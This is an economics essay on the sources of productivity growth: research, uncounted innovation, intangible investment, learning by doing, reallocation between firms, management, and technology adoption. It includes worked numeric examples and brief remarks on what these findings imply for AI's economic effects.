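In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask what kind of improvement TFP growth consisted of. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so a farm with an excellent harvester still produces little if nobody can plant the seed quickly. They use data on output and on capital and labour's shares of income to work out how fast machines improved compared with everything else.

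They find that the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people and all other sources of TFP combined. Those other sources added little or nothing. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP would have grown hardly at all through 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

If this is right, better management of people explains less of growth than Erdil and Barnett suppose, and technology explains more. That technology may not have come from laboratories, since a factory's own engineers also improve its machines. The result is also very provisional, because Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks were automated at each date by asking ChatGPT. They call this the weakest part of the paper and warn that the numbers are likely to change.

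### Doubts about the theory

*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, finds "considerable consensus about what the data show" among economists, despite intense debate. They disagree mostly about what causes the pattern and how to measure it.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide this year's productivity growth by this year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that affects productivity with a delay, over many years, and gradually loses its value. If research grows at a steady rate, the delay alone shouldn't change r much, because research effort was growing about as fast 20 years ago as it is now. The delay matters more when research growth speeds up or slows down, because productivity will respond only much later.

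The loss of value is the more serious problem. In agriculture, for example, a wheat variety that resists a fungus stops resisting it when the fungus evolves, so breeders have to keep working just to prevent yields from falling. Yields per breeder may grow slowly because much of the work is maintenance, not because new ideas are scarce. Alston and Pardey, who draw on agriculture because its records are unusually good, doubt that productivity growth has slowed because researchers have become less productive.

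Progress per scientist may also be falling because of how societies organise research. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that is losing speed, either because the road has become rougher or because the engine needs repairs. If scientists now spend more of their time on grant applications, for example, each will make less progress even if there are as many good ideas to find as ever. The formula fits the data equally well whether ideas are harder to find or research is badly organised. But a government can't make ideas easier to find, while it could reform its grant system and so get more from the same number of researchers.

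Growth might also continue without a growing population if researchers could keep getting better instead of more numerous. The economist Robert Lucas proposed a model in 1988 in which people's skills grow without limit, so growth can continue with a constant population. Jones replies that this works only if a child whose parents have twice the skills also learns twice as much in each hour of school, and he sees essentially no evidence for that. Under Lucas's model, growth would also have sped up in the twentieth century as Americans spent more years in education, but it did not.

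## How much innovation do research statistics miss?

In growth theory, a better method raises output no matter who thought of it, but official statistics count it as R&D only if it came from a certain kind of work. Designers, process engineers, shop-floor workers and people tinkering at home come up with improvements that the statistics leave out.

### Where the official line falls

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* counts a firm's work as R&D only if the findings are new to the firm and not already in use in its industry. Copying a competitor's product or taking it apart to see how it works doesn't qualify, however much the firm learns. The firm also has to record the results so that other researchers can reproduce them. Knowledge that stays in people's heads, such as much of what an experienced machinist knows, therefore doesn't count.

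| Counts as R&D | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Building and testing a prototype in order to improve it | Building more copies once testing is complete |
| Testing whether a technology will work in a new car | Market research and manufacturing start-up |
| New production methods that come out of tooling up a factory | Adjusting welding equipment to run as fast as possible |
| A more efficient algorithm based on new techniques | Adding features to a program with known methods |
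| Drug trials before approval | Most drug trials after approval |

Only some of the work done by the TSMC process engineers whom Patel and Erdil discussed counts as R&D. An engineer who adjusts a machine to get more working chips from it is doing ordinary production work, but running planned experiments to develop a new method of quality control can be R&D.

Most design doesn't count as R&D, because R&D must have an uncertain outcome and skilled designers usually know they can deliver what the client wants. Services are hard to classify because a new way of handling insurance claims, for example, may not involve a separate research project. Surveys can also miss work that does count as R&D. Small engineering firms often have no research department, and the OECD notes that they tend to record their R&D under "design and drawing".

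*Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t Always Represent Innovation*, an opinion piece from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites Chinese carmakers that speed up assembly by redesigning cars to have fewer parts. It attributes the gain to careful industrial design, not R&D. That may be too simple, since a carmaker that tests whether one casting can safely replace several parts is doing experimental development.

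### Innovators without research budgets

The EU asks firms directly whether they innovate. According to Eurostat's *Innovation profiles of enterprises* (2025), 51% of firms with at least ten workers were innovating or trying to in 2020–2022, but only 24% did any R&D or paid someone else to do it. More than half of the innovating firms therefore did neither.

The share of innovating firms that do no R&D depends heavily on the kind of innovation. It was 28% among firms that developed a product new to their market, and 76% among firms that developed a new business process themselves but no new product. R&D figures are therefore a particularly poor guide to improvements in business processes, which include production, delivery and administration.

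These counts of firms exaggerate how much innovation happens without research, partly because large firms are much more likely to do R&D than small ones. The survey also counts a product as an innovation if it is new to the firm, even if competitors already sell it. Only 11% of firms developed a product new to their market, but those firms had 36% of all turnover, and most of them did R&D.

The usual surveys appear to miss many innovative British firms. *Uncovering Hidden Innovators* (Vanino, 2026) links surveys to other data on individual firms, including records from the tax authority and the national research funding agency. It finds between 35,000 and 140,000 innovative firms that the standard definitions leave out, depending on how innovation is defined. Including them raises the share of employment in innovative firms by around 20%. Some of these firms may well do R&D, since the tax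 authority gives relief for it and the agency funds it, in which case the gap partly reflects incomplete surveys.

Research statistics almost entirely miss people who invent things for their own use. The OECD sorts those who do or fund R&D into businesses, universities, government, private non-profit bodies and the rest of the world, with no separate sector for households. The OECD's handbook on innovation, the *Oslo Manual*, now has a framework that includes households.

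Eric von Hippel of MIT has spent decades studying such users. In 2012 he and two colleagues published a survey of 1,173 British adults, 6.1% of whom had created or modified a consumer product in the previous three years. The researchers estimated that British consumers spent 1.4 times as much on this work, including the value of their time, as British firms spent on R&D for consumer products. In similar surveys, the ratio was about a third in the United States and an eighth in Japan.

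Even a large amount of household invention may explain little of measured growth. If a father builds a better pushchair in his garage, business output per hour doesn't change unless a firm takes up his design. Most of what he achieves is missing from both the growth figures and the research figures.

### Counting design, training and organisation as investment

Firms also pay for improvements that official accounts treat as running costs. In 2005 the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel proposed counting such spending as investment if its benefits last. *Intangible investment in the EU and US* describes their list of intangible capital (lasting assets without physical form), which includes databases, R&D, design, brands, training specific to the firm and organisational efficiency. American accounts already count software, R&D and artistic works such as films as investment.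 The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth since 1987 to software and artistic works, but reports no figure for training or reorganisation.

Adding an asset changes both sides of the growth accounts. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2024), in *Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data*, give the formula for output:

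new output growth = s × growth of intangible investment + (1 − s) × old output growth

Here s is intangible investment as a share of output, when output includes that investment. Suppose s is 10%, intangible investment grows 4% a year and the rest of output grows 2%. Counting intangible investment raises measured output growth from 2.0% to 2.2%. If intangible capital also grows 4% a year and earns 10% of income, it contributes 0.4 percentage points to growth. Suppose the other inputs grow 1% a year, so that TFP growth was 1.0% under the old method. Combined inputs now grow 1.3%, which leaves TFP growth of 0.9%. In this example, intangibles explain nearly a fifth of output growth, but TFP growth hardly changes.

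Corrado, Hulten and Sichel estimated in 2009 that intangible capital contributed 0.84 of the 3.09 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth in American business in 1995–2003. Training and organisation contributed 0.27 points, and design and other product development outside the sciences contributed 0.14. Scientific R&D contributed only 0.08, but that figure includes only the return to the firms that paid for it, not spillovers.

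The figure for organisation is the least reliable of these. Very few firms record how many hours their managers spend improving the business, so Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed that managers spend a fifth of their time on it. Not all of this spending is innovation, either. A training course may teach a method that every competitor already uses, and advertising may only win customers from a rival.

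In more recent work on the United States, Japan, Britain and nine EU economies, Bontadini and colleagues find that intangible capital contributed about as much to labour productivity growth after the 2008 financial crisis as before, even though TFP growth weakened. They suspect that new knowledge now spreads less easily from the firm that paid for it to others. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, covers intangible investment, including R&D and software, in 29 economies in its annual *World Intangible Investment Highlights*. This investment has kept growing, by 3.5% a year in real terms since 2008, and passed $10 trillion in 2025, according to The Jordan Times' *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level*.

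### Learning by doing

Some improvement comes without anybody setting money aside for it. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour rose about 2% a year for 15 years with no new investment. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had published a formula for such gains in 1936, after noticing that each aircraft took less labour than the ones before it. In Wright's law, N is the number of units built so far and b measures how fast producers learn:

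hours for the Nth unit = hours for the first unit × N^(−b)

Each doubling of N cuts the hours by the same percentage. Wright found a cut of about 20% for aircraft labour, which makes b about 0.32. If the 100th aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the 200th takes 800 and the 400th takes 640. The first of those doublings takes 100 more aircraft and the second takes 200, so learning slows unless production keeps growing.

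In his 1962 model of learning by doing, Kenneth Arrow measured experience by all the investment an economy had ever made, because he thought that people soon stop learning from repeating the same task, while new machines keep giving them new problems to solve. Each new machine embodies what people have learned so far, and so needs less labour than older ones. If 1% more experience raises productivity by n%, then:

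growth of output = growth of labour + n × growth of experience

In the long run experience grows as fast as output, so:

growth of output = growth of labour ÷ (1 − n)

In this model, if the learning exponent n is 0.32 and the workforce grows 1% a year, output grows 1.47% a year and output per worker grows 0.47%, without any research. Firms invest too little because what one firm learns also helps the others.

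By a rough calculation, learning could account for all measured TFP growth, leaving none to attribute to research. American business output has grown 2.9% a year since 1987. If cumulative output grew at that rate and Wright's b of 0.32 applied to everything, learning would add 0.93 percentage points of growth a year.

### Experience or research?

That can't be right, given the evidence from science budgets and research tax credits that research raises productivity. The trouble is that experience and research usually grow together, so a learning curve gives experience the credit for both. Allowing for both makes the yearly fall in cost roughly:

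fall in cost = b × growth of cumulative output + m

Here m is the fall in costs that would happen however much the firm produced, for example because a university discovers a better alloy. Suppose cumulative output grows 20% a year and costs fall 6% a year. Very different explanations fit these figures equally well, but they predict different cost declines if cumulative output starts growing 40% a year.

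| Explanation | b | m | Fall in cost at 20% growth | Fall in cost at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 0.30 | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| Half each | 0.15 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Outside progress only | 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Causation can also run the other way. When research lowers a product's cost, the product sells more, so production rises and looks like the cause of the lower cost.

Production records from the Second World War make it easier to measure how much experience reduces costs, because governments ordered aircraft and ammunition for military reasons, not because they had become cheaper. Production also rose and fell sharply instead of following a steady trend. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American wartime records to separate the effect of experience from a general trend over time, and finds that each accounted for about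 half of the fall in costs.

Halving Wright's b would reduce the contribution of learning to about 0.5 percentage points a year. That is close to the 0.52 points of TFP growth that remain after subtracting research, but I would not read much into the match, and it would leave almost nothing for better management or economies of scale. Data on bombers in their first years of production are also a poor guide to services such as haircuts and banking. Separating experience from trend doesn't separate learning from R&D either, since a large order can pay for engineers who do research on the product.

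The Liberty ships are the best-known wartime example. American yards built more than 2,700 of these cargo ships to a standard design, and the labour needed for each fell so quickly that economists treated them as a textbook case of learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records of the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. The yards had been adding equipment while they gained experience, and his estimates of learning changed markedly once he accounted for that equipment. The yards also achieved some of the productivity gain by letting quality fall.

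The yards seem to have kept what they did learn. Earlier studies reported that the shipbuilders' knowledge faded quickly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data and found that the rate of forgetting was much lower and may have been zero.

### What the gap means for AI

Innovation outside R&D supports Erdil and Barnett's historical claim, because the more TFP growth it explains, the less is left for formal research to explain. But it weakens the inference from that history that AI's inventive work will matter little, because an AI that can invent could speed up work in design offices and on production lines as well as in laboratories. If half of the 0.52 points of TFP growth not credited to research came from uncounted invention, counted research would still account for only 42% of TFP growth, but inventive work of all kinds would account for 71%.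 The one-half figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the actual share.

To produce the innovation that research statistics miss, AI would have to work in the places where it happens, or at least receive detailed information from them. This looks much more like the broad deployment that Erdil and Barnett expect than like a few AI laboratories transforming the economy by themselves. An AI that takes over a process engineer's job, for example, automates ordinary work and invention at the same time.

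Learning by doing supports their account more directly, because somebody has to build 100 more aircraft to get from the 100th to the 200th. If AI workers raised the growth of cumulative output to 10% a year, even a b half the size of Wright's would add 1.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. AI might also learn more from each unit built, because it could compare records from every factory, while a human engineer knows only one. Then b would rise, and past learning curves would understate the gains.

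## How much growth comes from better management and from moving resources between firms?

Average productivity can rise without anybody inventing anything. Suppose a town has two bakeries with 50 workers each. Ada's workers each bake 30 loaves an hour and Bert's bake 10, so the average is 20. If ten workers move from Bert's bakery to Ada's and bake at her bakery's rate, the average rises to 22, although neither bakery's output per worker has changed. The average would also reach 22 if no one moved but Bert raised his workers' output to 14 loaves by copying some of Ada's scheduling. If Bert closed and Ada hired all his staff, it would reach 30.

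All of these gains count as TFP growth, so they could account for much of the 0.52 percentage points a year that remain after subtracting research's contribution.

### Counting growth plant by plant

With records for individual factories, economists can split an industry's productivity growth into parts. For each plant that stays open, they calculate:

within = old share of output × change in productivity

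between = (old productivity − old industry average) × change in share

cross = change in productivity × change in share

The industry's total growth is the sum of these terms across plants, plus a term for plants that open or close. If Ada gains ten workers and improves from 30 loaves to 33, the town's average rises by 3.8 loaves (weighting by share of workers instead of output). The within term contributes 1.5 loaves, the between term 2.0 and the cross term 0.3.

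Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this method to American census data on factories. TFP in the average manufacturing industry rose about 10% between 1977 and 1987. They also tried a second version of the method, which averages each factory's old and new shares and so has no cross term.

| Share of TFP growth, 1977–87 | Old shares | Average of old and new shares |
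|---|---|---|
| Within plants | 48% | 65% |
| Between plants | −8% | 10% |
| Cross | 34% | none |
| Plants opening and closing | 26% | 25% |

The versions differ partly because of errors in the data. If a plant overstates its output one year, its productivity and market share both appear to jump, which inflates the cross term. Averaging the shares reduces this problem, but it also counts some real reallocation as improvement within plants. In both versions, new plants replacing old ones account for about a quarter of growth.

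The split also varies over the business cycle. In the second version, improvement within plants accounts for about 80% of TFP growth in upturns but about 50% in downturns, because weak plants shrink or close in recessions.

If reallocation supplied 35% of TFP growth across American business since 1987, the same share as in these factories under the second version, it added about 0.3 points a year. That is nearly as much as research contributes, but the two overlap. In the 1970s and 1980s, American steelmaking shifted from huge integrated mills to much smaller mini-mills. A new mini-mill that displaced an old mill counts as reallocation, while an old mill that retooled counts as improvement within a plant. The same technology could lead to either, so we can't tell from the split how much of the growth came from research.

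Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, look at innovation more directly, using data on private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They distinguish creative destruction, in which one firm's product displaces another's (their example is Amazon displacing bookshops), from firms improving their own products (theirs is new iPhones replacing old ones).

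Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer the mix of innovation from job gains and losses at firms. When one firm takes over another's market (creative destruction), the winner adds many jobs and the loser sheds many, whereas improving an existing product usually changes employment less. Very large job gains and losses are rarer than they would be if creative destruction dominated, so the researchers conclude that firms' improvements to their own products matter more. They also find that most growth comes from firms at least five years old. Their model attributes growth to innovation of some kind, so it can't show how much came from formal R&D.

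### How much do badly placed resources cost?

*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) estimates how much more factories could produce with the same technology, capital and labour. If one of two equally good firms gets cheap loans from a state bank and the other pays a moneylender's rates, the first buys machines until the last one adds very little output, while the second stops when another machine would still add a lot. Moving a machine from the first firm to the second would then raise total output.

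Hsieh and Klenow look for such cases by measuring revenue productivity, which is the value a plant produces per unit of capital and labour. In their model, all plants in an industry should have the same revenue productivity, because a plant with better methods would expand and cut its price until its advantage in revenue disappeared. Differences therefore indicate that something, such as a subsidy or a restriction on size, is keeping resources in the wrong place. If productivity and revenue productivity both follow a bell curve in logarithms:

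loss of log TFP = (E ÷ 2) × variance of log revenue productivity

E measures how readily customers switch between the products of different plants, and Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3. If the standard deviation of log revenue productivity is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the loss is 0.375. Perfect allocation would then raise TFP by about 45%.

Hsieh and Klenow use the United States as their benchmark instead of a perfect allocation, because even American plants differ a good deal, partly for reasons their model leaves out. Matching American allocation would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50% in China and 40 to 60% in India.

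They also calculate that better allocation added 2.0% a year to China's manufacturing TFP from 1998 to 2005, about a third of the country's industrial TFP growth. Klenow (2022) attributes 6 percentage points of the total 15% gain to state-owned firms, which shrank and became more like private ones. In India, allocation got worse between 1987 and 1994, which lowered manufacturing TFP by about 1.8% a year.

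These estimates depend heavily on E. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases China's potential gain from perfect allocation in 2005 from 87% to 184%. Measurement error is a bigger problem, because a plant that misreports its inputs looks the same in the data as a plant with too many or too few of them.

In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021) found a way to estimate the error by following plants over time. Suppose a factory has 150 workers but records only 100, so its revenue per worker looks 50% too high. If it hires 30 more and records them all, its recorded workforce grows 30%, but its true workforce and its revenue grow only 20%. So when a plant's revenue responds weakly to changes in its recorded inputs, that is a sign its productivity is overstated.

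Their correction cuts the potential gain from reallocation by 20% in India and by 60% in the United States. Without it, the American data imply that worsening allocation reduced manufacturing TFP growth by 1.75 percentage points a year in recent decades, which is hard to believe. The correction removes two thirds of the apparent decline. Restuccia, in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, a conference discussion of the same paper, points out that the results can still be read as showing a large gain for India, around 40% relative to the United States. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, find that two common measures of plant productivity are highly correlated in American data, yet the choice between them makes a critical difference to estimates of how efficient allocation is and how much it has declined.

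In *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) attribute about half of American TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 to better allocation. They focus on markups, the amount by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose $100 of inputs makes $150 of goods at a firm with a high markup and $110 at a firm with a low one. Moving those inputs from the second firm to the first adds $40 of output. Firms with high markups gained market share over this period, so measured TFP rose.

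Half of 0.9 points is 0.45, and adding 0.38 for research would leave less than 0.1 points for management within firms, learning by doing and economies of scale together. More likely, the contributions of research and better allocation overlap. A firm whose research gives it a better product can charge a high markup and still take customers from its competitors, and Baqaee and Farhi count reallocation that follows from new technology as better allocation. They also warn that their data are imperfect, because the sample covers only listed companies and they had to estimate which firms supply which.

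Allocation added to growth, even though Bils and colleagues found it getting worse. Both can be true because, as Baqaee and Farhi explain, allocation can improve on last year's and still fall further behind the best possible one. Suppose five workers move to Ada's bakery and better ovens double her output to 60 loaves per worker. The move helps raise the average to 37.5 loaves, but the best possible average is now 60% higher than the actual one, up from 50%.

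### Running firms better

Better management can also help a firm overtake its competitors, or catch up with them, without any new technology. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed what became the World Management Survey to measure how well firms are managed. Interviewers phone factory managers, ask open questions about 18 practices, such as how the factory tracks output or deals with poor performers, and score each answer from 1 to 5. Managers don't know that they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing.

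Bloom and Van Reenen's 2007 study covered 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Firms with higher management scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. In later work with Raffaella Sadun, they attributed about 30% of the TFP gap between the United States and other countries to management. The survey alone can't prove that better management caused the better performance, since a profitable firm can afford better managers.

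In 2013, Bloom and four colleagues published a randomised trial with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. A consultancy spent a month diagnosing problems at every firm, then four months helping a randomly chosen group put its advice into practice. The consultants introduced routines for tasks such as recording defects, maintaining looms and tracking yarn stocks. Productivity rose 17% in the first year. The owners had mostly not known about these practices or had doubted that they would be profitable. Competition hadn't forced them to change, partly because well-run firms grew slowly when their owners trusted only male relatives to run a new plant.

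Nine years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left, but they were still clearly better managed than the control group. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms.

Michela Giorcelli found lasting effects on a larger scale. In the 1950s, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American factories and helped other Italian firms get American machines. Budget cuts then excluded some firms that had already applied, and Giorcelli compared them with the firms that took part. Firms that sent managers had higher sales, productivity and survival rates for at least 15 years. The gains from new machines alone didn't last as long.

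### Gains that run out

The Indian and Italian results show that management can raise productivity a great deal, but they are evidence about its level. To sustain growth, management has to keep improving. If it had supplied all of the 0.52 points left over after research, American firms would have needed to become 21% more productive through better management alone between 1987 and 2024. That is more than the consultants achieved in mills that were far worse run than the typical American factory, so management probably supplied only part of it. (Accounts that treat organisational spending as an asset would credit some of that part to capital.)

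Reallocation has a similar limit. In the published version of their paper, Baqaee and Farhi (2020) estimate that removing all the misallocation caused by markups would raise American TFP by about 15%. Spread over 37 years, this gain would add nearly 0.4 percentage points to annual TFP growth during that period and nothing afterwards.

The limit on gains from reallocation rises when the best firms improve. Once all the town's bakers work for Ada, moving them brings no further gains, but if a new bakery opens with an oven that lets each worker make 45 loaves, moving them there raises the average by half. Reallocation can therefore contribute to growth for centuries, as long as better firms keep appearing. To the extent that research produces those firms, reallocation is one way research raises productivity, and the two shouldn't be treated as separate sources of growth.

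That "something" need not be research. Foster and colleagues list differences in managers' ability among the likely reasons why plants differ. They also cite a study which found that plants with advanced technology tend to be more productive, but that adopting the technology is only weakly related to changes in their productivity. This may be because good managers both run productive plants and buy modern equipment. New management methods can also raise the limit.

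### Why American manufacturing slowed

American manufacturing provides a test of some of these explanations because its productivity stopped growing. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) compares 1987–2007 with 2010–2022. Labour productivity growth fell from about 3.5% a year to near zero, and TFP growth fell from about 1.3% to near zero.

Lashkari and Pearce find that productivity growth slowed among both leading firms and the rest. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the leaders kept improving while other firms failed to keep up, which would suggest a problem with management or the spread of good methods. They define leaders as the largest tenth of firms in each narrow industry by number of employees. Both leaders and followers slowed down in the four industries with the fastest labour productivity growth before 2007,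 which include computers and transport equipment, and in the remaining industries. The leaders in the four fast industries account for about a quarter of the slowdown in labour productivity and nearly half of the slowdown in TFP.

The result changes if leaders are defined as the most productive firms instead of the largest. Those firms kept growing, and followers account for 88% of the slowdown in labour productivity. But the most productive firms are small, and different firms top the ranking from one period to the next. Some may rank highly because of a good year or a reporting error, so we can't safely conclude that American manufacturing could have kept growing by moving workers to the top-ranked firms.

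The main calculation also leaves out reallocation and covers only firms that stayed in business. Lashkari and Pearce think this makes little difference to the overall pattern, because manufacturing growth is similar whether they hold the weights fixed or let them change. Their calculation is better evidence that improvement slowed within many kinds of firm than that reallocation played no part.

R&D rose relative to both output and employment while productivity stalled. To see whether research had become less effective, Lashkari and Pearce divide the data into four-year periods and estimate:

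log productivity next period = α × log R&D now + φ × log productivity now + a constant for each industry

Here α is the percentage by which 1% more R&D raises productivity in the next period, and φ allows for industries that were already productive. For industries, α is a third to a half lower when estimated from all the data from 1987 to 2022 than from data ending in 2006. The full sample includes the earlier years, when α was higher, so the fall after 2006 was probably larger, but there are too few later periods to estimate it separately. The results for individual firms are less consistent.

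This supports the view that research was a substantial source of manufacturing growth and now yields less. It fits the finding by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find, though Lashkari and Pearce say that firms may instead have turned to harder problems or to work that productivity statistics miss. *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Mysterious Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, an NBER working paper, argues instead that imports caused the slowdown by stopping manufacturing output from growing after 2000, which left factories underused and squeezed the profits that had paid for equipment and R&D. That is hard to reconcile with Lashkari and Pearce's finding that R&D rose. But if weak demand also lowered productivity directly, their α would fall even if each research project was as fruitful as before.

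## How much growth comes from adopting technology invented elsewhere?

A country can grow by copying foreign machines, seeds and software, just as Bert can bake more loaves by copying Ada's scheduling. Most countries get most of their technology this way, because a few rich economies do most of the world's research. In a 2004 survey, the economist Wolfgang Keller put foreign technology's share of productivity growth at 90% or more for most countries. That figure is rough. *Technology Diffusion*, a handbook chapter by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, lists Keller's work among studies that measure technology only indirectly. Even an accurate figure wouldn't measure how much growth comes from research, because much of that foreign technology itself came from research.

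### Growing by catching up

The technological frontier is the best technology and practice in use anywhere. A country far behind it has many proven methods to copy, so it can grow faster than the frontier itself. As it copies more of them, fewer remain and its growth slows. In the simplest version, a country closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year:

growth of follower = growth of frontier + c × gap

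The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of frontier productivity to the follower's, and the follower closes a fraction c of it each year. Suppose the frontier grows 2% a year, c is 2%, and the follower starts at a fifth of frontier productivity. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so copying adds 3.2 percentage points to the frontier's 2%, and the follower grows 5.2% a year at first. The gap halves every 35 years.

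| Years since the start | Productivity relative to the frontier | Growth from closing the gap | Growth from the frontier's advance | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 45% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 67% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 105 | 82% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

If the follower does no research of its own, it gets each year's new technology from abroad, so the 2.0 points in the fourth column also come from adoption. Adoption then accounts for all of its growth, even after a century.

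### How late technology arrives and how much people use it

Most poor countries did not catch up like this. Average income in Western countries and Japan was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. One reason is that technology spreads slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. It attributes at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

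A country can also have a technology and hardly use it, as when only the capital city has telephones. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate late arrival from light use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They fit a curve to the use of each technology in each country, after allowing for the size of its economy. In simplified form:

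log of use = a + b × time + k × log(years since invention − lag)

A longer lag shifts the curve to the right, while a lower value of a shifts it down. Use of a technology grows very fast just after it arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country where use is still growing very fast probably adopted it recently. The lag can be estimated this way only if the data go back far enough to show growth slowing. Comin and Mestieri dropped about a third of their cases because the estimated lag was implausible or too imprecise.

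Countries adopted a technology an average of 42 years after its invention, but this lag shrank over time, from 130 years for the spinning machines of 1779 to 47 for electricity and 6 for the internet. Lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But non-Western countries used a technology on average only 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the difference was larger for newer technologies.

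Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model to see how much of the widening income gap they explain. In the model, differences in adoption multiply the gap by 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual 3.9-fold increase. The late arrival of technologies accounts for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the gap widened because of lighter use of technologies. Without this difference in use, the relative incomes of the two groups in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

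The model also comes close to the average growth of non-Western countries over those 180 years, predicting 0.84% a year when the actual rate was 0.86%. Comin and Mestieri chose the frontier's growth rate to match modern Western growth, which makes this result weaker evidence for the model. The difference in growth between Western and non-Western countries is a better test, because they did not use income data to set it.

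Light use can have many causes. A country may have few cars because it lacks roads, because banks won't lend, because politicians protect the railway, or simply because it is poor. Comin and Mestieri's main estimate assumes that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they let demand rise faster than income, adoption explains 67% of the divergence instead of 75%. They don't claim to know why use diverged, and they note that the obvious explanations fit poorly, since geography hasn't changed and institutions in poor countries have moved closer to those in rich ones.

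The newest technologies may be spreading more evenly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) adds recent digital and renewable energy technologies to the data and estimates that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, but the gap has begun to narrow for technologies invented after 2000.

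### The dispute over East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan caught up faster than almost any other economies, so they should be the clearest case of growth through imported technology. A 1993 World Bank book took this view. Birdsall explains in *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* that the Bank argued the push to export helped these economies learn new technology, which raised TFP quickly.

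*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1995) found instead that most of the growth came from adding inputs. A draft of the paper put growth in output per person at 6 to 7% a year over two and a half decades. But a rising share of people had jobs, workers were better educated, and many had left farming for factories. After adjusting for these changes, output per worker outside agriculture grew only 3 to 4% a year. Investment had also doubled, tripled or quadrupled as a share of GDP, except in Hong Kong. Young considered the remaining TFP growth normal by the standards of rich countries and Latin America. *A Tale of Two Cities*, his earlier comparison of Hong Kong and Singapore, put Singapore's TFP growth in the 1970s and 1980s at close to zero.

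Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked these results using prices. If output equals what workers and the owners of capital receive, TFP growth can also be calculated from their pay:

TFP growth = s × growth of the return to capital + (1 − s) × growth of wages

Suppose capital's share of income is 40% and wages grow 4% a year. If heavy investment in machines lowers the return to capital by 6% a year, TFP growth is zero (0.4 × −6 + 0.6 × 4). If the return stays the same, TFP growth is 2.4%. Hsieh found that the return in Singapore had stayed roughly constant, and his estimate of TFP growth there is more than 2 percentage points a year higher than Young's. His estimate for Taiwan is 1 point higher, and the two methods give similar estimates for South Korea and Hong Kong.

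With consistent data, both methods should give the same answer. In Singapore they don't, because the national accounts show so much investment that the return to capital should have fallen sharply, but the return investors see did not. Later work attributes part of the conflict to subsidies, tax breaks and monopoly profits, which make that return a poor measure of what capital adds to output. So I would not put much weight on either figure for Singapore.

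The dispute matters less for adoption than it first appears, because a country can import a great deal of technology without any TFP growth. The gain from equipment bought at full price counts as capital deepening. Young himself describes how Singapore's government pushed the country into technologically advanced industries. His figures do show that the new equipment required exceptional saving, since investment grew much faster than output.

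### Electric motors in American factories

Adoption can take decades even in the country that leads in a technology. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

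David's explanation was that a factory had to change much more than its source of power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s.

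An economist who compared productivity growth in the 1920s with research in the same decade would miss the contribution of the electric motor, which engineers had developed decades earlier. Adopting the motor also took some original work, since somebody had to work out how to lay out an electric factory. Research surveys would probably count little of that work.

### What American research does for other countries

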